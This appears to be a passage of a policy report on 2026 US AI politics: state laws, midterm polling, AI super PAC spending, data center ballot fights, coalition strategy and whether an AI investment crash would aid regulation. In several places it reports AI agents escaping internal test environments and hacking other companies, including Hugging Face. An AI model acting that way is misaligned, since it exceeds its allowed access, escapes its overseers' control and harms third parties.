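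The dates do not show which is true. In September 2026 politicians were dealing with the hacks, falling public confidence, appeals for regulation from AI executives and a midterm election on November 3. Possible presidential candidates were also hurrying to publish AI plans, according to Cappelletti, and Newsom is one of them. Any of these could have produced the burst of activity, and they influenced one another. Executives called for regulation partly because of the hacks, and their warnings probably frightened voters.

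California's timing is especially misleading because the state's legislative calendar explains part of it. The law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the governor had until September 30 to sign or veto the year's bills. He would therefore have been signing AI laws that month even without the summer's hacks. Legislators had introduced both auditing bills in early 2025, more than a year before news of an agent attacking Hugging Face, so the hacks cannot have inspired those bills, though they may have made a veto harder.

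A measure's content is better evidence of what prompted it than its date. Newsom told agencies to consider widening the definition of a reportable safety incident to cover "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers", which could not have been written before those incidents. The accord's promise about unintended hacking is nearly as specific. The content of the 1938 drug act similarly reflects the elixir deaths.

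Newsom also changed his position. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and to hire outside auditors. In September 2026 he asked how the state could require both. Because the same official came to favor much the same ideas, differences between politicians cannot explain the shift. But he was nearing the end of his term and had less reason to fear driving AI companies out of California, and by then some of those companies wanted regulation themselves.

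Some lawmakers who heard the alarm did not push for immediate legislation. After the White House lunch, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised to "keep steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any legislation. Senator Brian Schatz, who supported Warner's bill, did not think the hacks were reason enough to interrupt the campaign. He said the Senate should return to Washington before the election only if AI caused a catastrophic event, and should otherwise take up the issue afterward.

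## Can anger over jobs, electricity bills and chatbots produce rules for frontier AI?

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in the November 3 midterms and that opposition to data centers helped shape important races. But very few voters said AI had decided their vote. Much of the anger is about electricity, land and jobs, and supporters of frontier safety rules disagree about whether they can use it.

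### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

AI came last among 13 issues that 1,502 registered voters said they cared about in a September 2026 poll (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll was for a new group started by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, so its sponsor had no reason to want that result. When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked after the election what had driven people's votes, AI was again last, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). About 4 in 10 voters called the economy the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy (PBS News, 2026, *AP Voter Poll*).

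In exit polls, by contrast, more than half of voters called data centers a major factor, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and the libertarian magazine Reason ran *It was a data center election after all* (2026). But a voter can have several major factors and only one top issue, and someone furious about a power bill may well name the economy. The 1 percent figure therefore probably understates how much electricity costs mattered. The exit polls are also a poor guide to how many voters care about testing frontier models.

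Low salience means a legislator is unlikely to lose a seat for ignoring frontier safety, and probably won't lose one for voting for safety rules either. That leaves more of the decision to donors, lobbyists and party leaders. But voters are not indifferent. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

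Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the panel Mills covered that voters weren't angry about one specific thing but felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". A feeling that general could support almost any AI law, but candidates mostly connected it to data centers. According to a Washington Post analysis cited in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, candidates in at least 45 states mentioned AI on their websites, and data centers were by far the largest share of the AI policies they discussed.

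### Little confidence in either party

Few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI when AP-NORC polled them in the fall, and 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling it, according to Fortune. Democrats had a significant advantage in a September survey of 1,074 likely voters, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. Both results could be right, since Democrats can lead among people who choose a party while many others choose neither.

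Voters who want rules but don't expect either party to write good ones may not reward the party that tries. But because neither party is clearly identified with AI rules, politicians in both can still support them without breaking with their own side. A frontier safety bill will need support from both parties because of the Senate's 60-vote threshold and Trump's veto power.

### What the AI money bought

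Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Most of it came from two networks:

- **Leading the Future** wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors.
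- **Public First** wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. The company itself has given millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

Both networks supported candidates from each party. Their biggest fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The industry's money may have defeated Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported frontier safety rules. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode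 AI, an advocacy group that favors safety rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him.

The networks then became cautious. Sledge calculated from federal filings that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. They spent the most on such a race in South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future backed Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, and *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts it at nearly $4.1 million.

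These defeats don't prove that voters were punishing AI companies. Most Republicans backed by either network lost. Public First, on the safety-minded side, spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary to help Rhett Marques, who then lost the House race to a Democrat. It also spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and the Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated him. A good year for Democrats would explain both results.

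Money can also influence legislators who never face an attack. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs, and that this fear has weakened because the super PACs' largest bets failed. The same may be true of AI. Leading the Future began with about $100 million and ended the campaign with just over $20 million. In October even Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

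### What voters decided in November

Voters took the anti-development side in 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centers. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposed review of data centers and other developments. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the panel that Democrats and Republicans differed little in places that voted for restrictions.

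Democrats also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans after campaigning for tough rules on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Some Republicans had also supported tough rules. Chuck Gray won his party's primary for Wyoming's open House seat after calling for a federal ban on data centers, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026).

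A few races touched on frontier safety more directly. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) reports that Democratic groups ran advertisements against House Republicans over a 2025 vote on a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and that challengers beat incumbents in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. The moratorium would have blocked frontier laws as well as chatbot laws. But no one can tell how many of those seats would have changed hands without the advertisements. CBS News found that most Republican voters opposed a data center in their area and voted for Republican candidates anyway.

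Anger at the technology industry was also not enough to pass every proposal aimed at it. In California, a 5 percent tax on the wealth of billionaires appeared headed for defeat the morning after the election, after technology leaders had paid for a large campaign against it. Governor Gavin Newsom and his successor, Xavier Becerra, who both want stricter rules for frontier AI, also opposed the tax.

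### Do safety advocates need a broad coalition?

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that people worried about catastrophe should join forces with people who have more ordinary complaints. ("Normies" are ordinary people outside the field.) The argument has roughly five premises:

1. Experts who lobbied behind closed doors have not got AI regulated.
2. Warnings about extinction attract few people. At most a couple of hundred came to a San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026.
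3. Worries about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers can attract many more.
4. These worries have the same underlying cause as the risk of extinction, which is that a few companies are building a powerful technology without answering to anyone.
5. Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and the organized groups that show up will shape the law.

Researchers' advice shaped SB 53 without a mass movement behind it, so the claim that experts have failed is too strong. However, Congress has passed nothing comparable.

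The claims about what attracts people have better support. In a 2025 poll cited by Transformer, existential risk ranked last among AI concerns in every demographic group, and message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues had a similar result. Both came before the hacking incidents of summer 2026, which made catastrophe seem more plausible to people in Engagious' focus groups. The November votes confirmed that data centers can bring people to the polls, or at least that voters have strong opinions about them.

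The argument is weakest where it moves from a shared cause to a shared remedy. A resident who distrusts an unaccountable company may be satisfied if it builds its data center in another county, and a parent may be satisfied if the chatbot stops talking to children about suicide. Neither outcome requires testing whether a model can help make a virus. European opponents of GM soy did get technical rules, but their governments could hold up approvals.

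Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First makes the best case for the fifth premise. He told Transformer that if the AI safety community stays out of ordinary politics, "its concerns will be left out". Trump's December 2025 order fits his warning, since its exemptions covered child safety and data centers but not frontier AI laws such as SB 53, which had no comparable public following.

### Backing the same rule for different reasons

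People can also cooperate without agreeing on what is wrong. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow the term **incompletely theorized agreement** from constitutional law to describe people agreeing on a practical measure while still disagreeing about why it is right. They recommend such agreements when a problem is urgent and the disagreement is unlikely to end soon. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments with very different philosophies endorsed.

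Stix and Maas suggest that researchers worried about present harms, such as biased software, and those worried about more advanced AI could both support limits on military AI, protection against AI-generated disinformation, and norms for publishing research that criminals could misuse. They also cite scientists who agreed on concrete goals for missile defense and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. By contrast, a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in 2003 reduced their field to a caricature. These few selected cases are weak evidence that unity brings influence, and none involved unions, parents or people living beside a construction site.

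The idea still helps to distinguish a bargain from an overlap. In a bargain, a union might support tests of frontier models in return for safety advocates' help with a law on layoffs, and could lose interest once it had that law. Whistleblower protection is an overlap. A union wants it because employers retaliate against workers, and a safety researcher wants it because an employee may be the first to know that a model is dangerous, so each would defend it without the other. Even so, negotiators left whistleblower protection out of the final RAISE Act.

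The Senate's 99–1 vote for Marsha Blackburn's amendment in 2025 may be the best example in AI policy. Frontier models were not her main concern, but the amendment also left California and New York free to regulate them.

Stix and Maas acknowledge three dangers. An agreement can collapse when the technology changes, because nobody has worked out its limits. It can cut short a debate that would have led everyone to a better policy. And it can settle on a vague principle, such as responsible development, when a list of required tests would have done some good. The last danger is already visible. Brad Carson, who co-founded the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Curi that the November results meant voters wanted "rules for AI and data centers". Nearly everyone in this dispute could endorse that phrase, even people who want opposing policies.

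### Could populism produce the wrong rules?

Leicht, who worries that an AI bubble would discredit warnings about frontier AI, also opposes building a popular movement. According to Transformer, he thinks the safety field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. He also expects that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints would drop extinction risk, because the demands that draw crowds, such as data center moratoriums, aren't necessarily good policy.

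Tran (2026) writes in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* that local concerns about data centers are partly real and partly overstated. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, heard people in focus groups call the buildings "soulless" and wonder whether they would expand surveillance. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes land-use fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effects on jobs and daily life. If that is right, blocking a data center will not relieve the anxiety, and legislators who take complaints about land use literally will regulate the wrong thing.

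Senator Bernie Sanders, a populist who opposes data centers, has also taken up extinction risk. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people warning of extinction, and by September he had a bill to ban superintelligence. Leicht was probably wrong, at least in this case, to expect populists to forget about catastrophe. But the bill defines superintelligence very broadly, which gave him reason to worry about how populists would write the law.

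The danger to experts' credibility is harder to judge. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had reportedly posted in an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that climate activists warned of disaster for decades without causing much violence against oil executives, and that political organizing gives angry people an alternative to violence. The climate movement is only one comparison, and the attack could still make legislators less willing to meet campaigners who had nothing to do with it.

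### Can people who doubt superintelligence support frontier rules?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI will remain a tool people can control and that its effects will spread over decades. They still consider AI important, and compare it with electricity and the internet.

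Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating progress in the laboratory from use in the world. Researchers may invent a better method in a few months. Companies then have to turn it into products, and hospitals, banks and courts have to change how they work, which they do slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence would automatically give a machine power over people, because power depends on money, equipment and institutions, and people can withhold access to them.

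These skeptics of superintelligence still want regulation. They favor transparency from developers, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, all of which would make society more resilient whatever AI turns out to be. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few licensed developers, partly because that would concentrate power. Their position shows that people can support frontier safety rules without believing in superintelligence. A skeptic can support incident reporting, for example, because it would help show whether skeptics or believers are right.

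People who expect much faster progress reply that slow adoption offers less protection than it seems to. An AI company can use a new model for its own research immediately, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. A model can also do damage before any customer adopts it, as OpenAI's agent did when it left a test and hacked Hugging Face. Todd also found that recent forecasts have mostly been too low.

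Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that proving theorems is different from running an institution, and Kapoor's earlier work on unreliable agents partly supports them. The hacking is a more serious problem for their view, because slow adoption did not prevent it, but it is less of a problem for their policies, since they would also want companies to report such an incident.

In late 2025, the two of them and several *AI 2027* authors published a list of points they agreed on, including the value of transparency, audits and reporting. Stix and Maas had recommended a similar approach. The list covers much of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, but not a pause or a federal power to block a release, which would require skeptics and believers to agree first on how dangerous a model is.

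### Would a halt on data centers reduce severe risk?

A long enough halt to data center construction could slow the growth of computing power, but not immediately. Companies have already started building most of the American data centers they expect to open in 2027, according to Curi. Texas has 41 percent of the new capacity planned for 2028, and its next governor, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on a moratorium until the state passes a law on data centers. A moratorium of more than six months would cause long delays there. Including other states, nearly two-thirds of the capacity planned for 2028 could be delayed. Most analysts, however, do not expect Democrats to block construction permanently.

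Having less computing power does not necessarily make a company's models less powerful. As an invented example, suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, plans to add 60, and intends to use 40 of the 160 to train its next model. If only 20 of the new units arrive on time, it has 120 in total. It can still use 40 for training by cutting the amount left for customers and other work from 120 to 80. It would lose revenue and might have less to invest later, so some slowdown is likely, though it could also build elsewhere or find more efficient methods.

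A halt to construction would do nothing about models that already exist. The agents that hacked other companies in 2026 ran on computers already in service. The delay would help if governments used it to set up testing, but Hinojosa's conditions for ending her moratorium concern water, electricity, air and property rights. Once Texas had met those, construction could resume with no new safety requirement for any model.

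A moratorium would be more useful as leverage. A state that controls building permits could grant them only to companies that let outside auditors examine their frontier models, much as European governments did with GM crops. None of the campaign proposals described here included this condition. It would also do little for voters who dislike the data centers, which would still be built.

### Could a chatbot law help regulate frontier models?

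How much a chatbot law helps frontier safety depends on what kind of institution it creates. California's SB 243 lets injured people sue, which may make companies more careful, but it doesn't create a body of inspectors. Persily thinks existing liability law could handle some specific harms but is inadequate for existential risk. People can sue only after they have been hurt, and no court could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe.

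SB 243 also requires companion chatbot companies, starting in July 2027, to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. Incident reports under SB 53 go to a different agency, the Office of Emergency Services. Expertise in suicide prevention is little help in assessing a report that an AI agent broke into a computer network, so SB 243 adds almost nothing to the state's ability to oversee frontier models.

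Legislators could write a chatbot law that covers more than the product that prompted it, as the drug act of 1938 did. The law could require developers to report any serious failure of a model's safeguards to one agency with technical staff, whether a chatbot violated its rules on self-harm or an agent escaped its test environment. Parents and frontier safety advocates could both support it for their own reasons.

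California's new registry of AI auditors may become useful in this way, because auditors could check both a chatbot's protections for children and a frontier model's resistance to misuse if a later law requires it. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, told the panel that he understood the idea of starting with children, but that AI was moving too fast to address one issue at a time. He called for a federal agency able to evaluate AI systems before release.

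## Would a crash in AI investment help or hurt safety regulation?

Voters turned against data centers in 2026 while investors were still spending record sums to build them. If that investment collapsed, AI companies might become easier to regulate, or officials might decide that AI had been overrated and lose interest in rules for frontier models.

### How AI shares can fall while AI improves

A share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn, so it can fall after a good year if they expected a better one. Suppose investors expect an AI company's yearly revenue to grow from $10 billion to $40 billion, and value the company at ten times the expected $40 billion, or $400 billion. If revenue reaches only $30 billion, and investors become less hopeful and value the company at six times that, or $180 billion, its shares lose 55 percent of their value even though revenue has tripled.

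OpenAI is a milder real example. It ended November 2026 with annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) of about $50 billion, compared with $13 billion in actual revenue for 2025. Investors were still disappointed because the figure had not grown in two months and was about 20 percent below the company's target. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites insiders who said customers had not increased their spending after the company released a new model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI also lost $13.5 billion on its operations in the previous quarter.

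The news contributed to a sell-off on December 4. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 2.4 percent and the cloud company Oracle dropped to its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia fell 7.8 percent after a report that it would miss a deadline for filing its accounts, a problem unrelated to how good AI is. The deeper worry, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), is whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the spending on chips and data centers.

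This was a bad day, not yet a crash. Investors have not given up on AI as a whole, since Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock market debut ever.

A real crash would probably slow AI progress somewhat, because companies that cannot raise money have to cut research. But the data centers they had already built would remain, and a glut of chips would make computing cheap for whoever was left. Leicht thinks companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of construction.

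### The case that a crash would open a policy window

Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, makes the boldest case that a crash would help regulation. Remmelt, an activist who wants to restrict AI companies, expects a crash to leave their executives short of money and distracted, turn journalists against them, and make the public angry about the waste. Campaigners could then win restrictions that the companies would have blocked in better times.

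The alternative is to wait for a "warning shot", an AI accident frightening enough to change policy. Remmelt considers this riskier because nobody knows when such an accident will happen, and an AI capable of causing one would already be dangerous. Governments might also respond by paying the same companies to build supposedly safer models.

Remmelt expects that after a crash, people would ridicule warnings about powerful AI and no one would be persuaded by them. He wants a broad movement, willing to use civil disobedience, to campaign on other grounds. Some restrictions could serve both those other causes and AI safety. For example, environmentalists might support a limit on computing power to save electricity, and it would also limit the training of frontier models.

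The argument's weak point is the claim that companies could no longer resist regulation. AI super PACs spent $79 million on the 2026 elections, about 0.6 percent of what OpenAI alone lost in one quarter. A company could afford lobbyists until it was nearly bankrupt. Commenters on Remmelt's post also pointed out that Google has plenty of other income, and that a larger company would probably buy a failing AI developer. A crash might therefore leave fewer companies developing frontier AI, and those companies would have more political experience.

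### What Congress could have ready

In *After the AI Crash*, Asad Ramzanali (2026) sees a crash as a chance for reform and focuses more on preparation than on protest. He starts from what he calls a math problem: J.P. Morgan analysts expect companies to invest $5 trillion in AI infrastructure over five years, and estimate that the industry needs $650 billion in annual revenue to justify it.

The shortfall could spread because the companies own parts of one another. Nvidia, for example, invests in AI developers, which use the money to buy Nvidia's chips. If one developer fails, Nvidia loses a customer and an investment. Much of the borrowing is also hard to see. Meta's $27 billion data center in Louisiana does not appear on its balance sheet because a separate legal entity took out the loans. Pension funds and life insurers help fund this kind of lending, so the losses could reach people who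 never chose to invest in AI.

Ramzanali expects Congress to act hastily after a crash and to shelve any reform that takes time to work out. He wants lawmakers to debate these proposals beforehand:

1. Ban the investments that chip and cloud companies make in their own customers, require disclosure of data center debt, and stop state and local subsidies for data centers.
2. Prosecute any fraud under existing criminal law.
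3. Buy bankrupt data centers cheaply and turn them into a public cloud computing service.
4. Pay for AI research in fields such as medicine if companies stop doing so.
5. Expand unemployment insurance, hire laid-off technology workers for public projects, and limit surveillance at work.
6. Forbid companies that develop AI models to own data centers or make chips.
7. Regulate AI models, cloud computing and chips somewhat like public utilities, under a new federal agency.
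8. Ban advertising, prices and wages based on surveillance of individuals.

None of the eight proposals would require anyone to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The seventh comes closest because it includes a rule that cloud companies must know who their customers are, which could make it harder for criminals to rent computing power anonymously. The new agency would deal with privacy, competition and transparency. The sixth proposal might slow frontier development by cutting off money from chip and cloud companies, but the third and fourth would keep some computing and research going.

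Ramzanali deliberately left out severe risks. He mentions terrorists using AI to design biological weapons as a separate crisis that deserves its own plans. That is a reasonable way to limit a paper, but Congress might not take up those separate plans.

MacCarthy (2025), in *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts*, proposes a second agenda that also omits frontier safety. He wants data centers to pay in advance for the power plants and lines built to serve them, so that households don't have to pay if the data centers close. This concern is realistic, since customers did end up paying for many abandoned nuclear plants. He also wants governments to take over stranded energy projects and support practical uses of AI.

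Ramzanali says that whether AI will repay investors is a separate question from how good the technology is. MacCarthy, writing a year before the Riemann proof, thought the investment would fail because AI models were "probably about as good as they are going to get". Someone who thinks models won't get much better has little reason to propose tests for more dangerous ones.

### The case that a crash would close it

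Leicht's *Bubble Politics* argues that many AI investments will fail even if AI transforms the world, because they depend on incompatible futures. Some investors are betting that a few countries will run AI for everyone else, and others that every country will build its own data centers. They can't both be right. When one group sells, nervous investors elsewhere may follow, and the public would see the sell-off as a burst bubble.

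Leicht expects a crash to hurt the credibility of experts on frontier AI. To get officials' attention, they have emphasized the most impressive test results and the largest investment figures. He warns that officials keep old memos and will compare them with the falling share prices. An expert could truthfully reply that the forecast was about technology, not share prices, but Leicht thinks this would sound like an excuse. He advises experts to "go into hiding a little bit" until the conversation picks up again.

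Leicht predicts that a crash would lead to neglect of catastrophic risk and to populist crackdowns. He also expects government support for the AI industry to lose credibility, which would benefit the environmentalists, unions and copyright holders who opposed it.

People who work on AI safety have another reason to fear a crash, because some of their largest donors hold shares in AI companies. Nvidia's shares fell by about 60 percent during 2022, and a similar fall across the industry could force safety organizations to cut staff just as their arguments became unpopular. A crash could also reduce Public First's political funding, which comes partly from Anthropic. But the donors to Leading the Future, on the other side, are technology investors too, so its funding would also shrink.

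Leicht concedes that a small crash could help. Officials who judge AI by its products overlook what companies do with unreleased models, and a fall in prices might lead them to consider the two separately. The 2026 hacks of other companies by AI agents have since strengthened that point. The agents escaped from internal tests, so the danger did not depend on how well any product was selling.

### What followed three earlier crashes

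The Nasdaq lost about 80 percent of its value in the dot-com crash, between March 2000 and October 2002. About 4,800 of the 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies founded during the boom had disappeared by mid-2003, according to Ramzanali. The losses alone did not produce a major law. Enron, an energy company that had expanded into internet infrastructure, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts. In April 2002 the House passed a fairly weak bill on corporate accounting. In June the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted to an enormous accounting fraud. The Senate passed a stronger bill 97 to 0 three weeks later, and President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July.

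The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts, created a board to inspect auditors, and protected employees who report fraud. It did not address the dangers of the internet. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission had asked Congress for a law on online privacy, but in October 2001, under a new chairman, it withdrew its support. The change of administration and the September 11 attacks probably mattered more than the dot-com crash, but investors' losses did not get the privacy law passed.

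Most of Sarbanes-Oxley has lasted, although Congress later exempted many small and newly listed companies from its most expensive audit requirement.

President Barack Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The act required stress tests for large banks, moved many private derivatives trades into supervised clearinghouses, and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In this case, the law regulated mortgages and derivatives themselves because their failure had caused the financial damage.

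The bureau is Ramzanali's best evidence for preparing early. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed a similar agency in an article before the crisis. Bigger ideas, such as banking at post offices, got serious attention only about five years after the crisis, he told Hendrix, and by then Congress had turned to other issues.

Dodd-Frank has been weakened more than Sarbanes-Oxley. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in 2023, and the government guaranteed all its deposits. In 2025 Congress nearly halved the limit on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, and the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff.

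FTX, a large cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been lobbying for a Senate bill to put much of the crypto market under federal supervision. The bill stalled after FTX failed, partly because he had supported it. Regulators sued other exchanges in 2023, and a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in 2024.

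The crypto industry recovered quickly. Its main super PAC network spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, and in 2025 the new administration dropped the government's case against Coinbase, the largest American exchange. That July, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which requires companies that issue stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value) to back them with safe assets. Crypto companies wanted the law because it made their product more respectable. The law would not have prevented FTX from misusing customers' deposits.

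FTX's collapse also hurt AI safety organizations directly. Bankman-Fried's foundation had promised more than $100 million in grants in 2022 to several causes, including AI safety, and it closed within days of the collapse.

| Crash | Main federal law | Time from the start of the crash | What the law addressed | How it has held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-com, from March 2000 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 28 months | Accounting fraud; nothing on internet technology | Mostly intact, with exemptions for smaller companies |
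| Financial crisis, from September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | 22 months | Banks, mortgages and derivatives | Loosened in 2018; consumer bureau weakened in 2025 |
| FTX, November 2022 | GENIUS Act | 32 months | Stablecoins, which did not cause the collapse | Takes effect by January 2027 |

### Which parts of each argument hold up?

Remmelt is right that companies lose power after a crash, but they may not lose it for long. Auditors could not stop Sarbanes-Oxley in the summer of 2002, but crypto companies were spending money to elect a friendly Congress within two years of their disgrace, before Congress had passed any law on crypto. Fraud also seems to have mattered more than falling prices. Ramzanali says there is no evidence of criminal fraud in AI today, so a crash without a scandal might produce much less law than these cases suggest. Some crashes have led to little new law. After the American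 stock market fell by more than a fifth in one day in October 1987, the best-known reform was a set of rules for pausing trading.

Ramzanali's advice to prepare is well supported. Warren had proposed her agency before it was needed, and a Senate committee had already approved the stronger accounting bill when WorldCom admitted misstating its accounts. But the same evidence implies that Congress would choose from proposals about whatever had gone wrong. After an AI crash, that would be debt, circular investments and lost pensions. A bill on testing frontier models could be just as ready and still look irrelevant. Congress would also be busy with the economic damage. Ramzanali cites an estimate that an AI crash on the scale of the dot-com bust could destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth.

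Leicht's point about credibility holds in a narrower form. A crisis raises the standing of people who warned about that particular crisis, as it did for Warren, and discredits proposals associated with the culprits, such as the bill Bankman-Fried supported. After an AI crash, officials would probably listen to those who had warned about overinvestment. Frontier safety experts would not be the culprits, but some have worked closely with AI companies, and all have said that AI is a bigger deal than most people think.

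His prediction was more worrying in 2025 than it is now. The case for frontier safety rules then rested largely on forecasts, and officials can now also consider hacks that have already happened. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are already law, and legislators would have to vote to repeal them. A crash would still likely do some damage, because it would help Sacks, who already dismissed warnings about AI without one, persuade others.

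The dot-com and FTX cases also support Leicht because the laws that followed did little about the risks of the internet and cryptocurrency themselves, and both technologies spread further after the crashes. Neither could then hack companies by itself, so the comparison cannot show how legislators would treat a technology that became visibly more dangerous while its makers were losing money.

A financial law could still help frontier safety if its drafters planned for it. Sarbanes-Oxley relied mainly on outside inspection, personal responsibility for executives and protection for whistleblowers, all of which safety advocates want for AI. A law against misleading investors could require an AI company's chief executive to certify its published safety tests along with its accounts.

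A bailout would give the government even more leverage. Ramzanali opposes one, but says any help for companies should give the public something in return, such as a share of ownership. In 2009, the government made General Motors replace its chief executive as a condition of further aid. It could similarly require an AI company seeking a bailout to let inspectors test its unreleased models.
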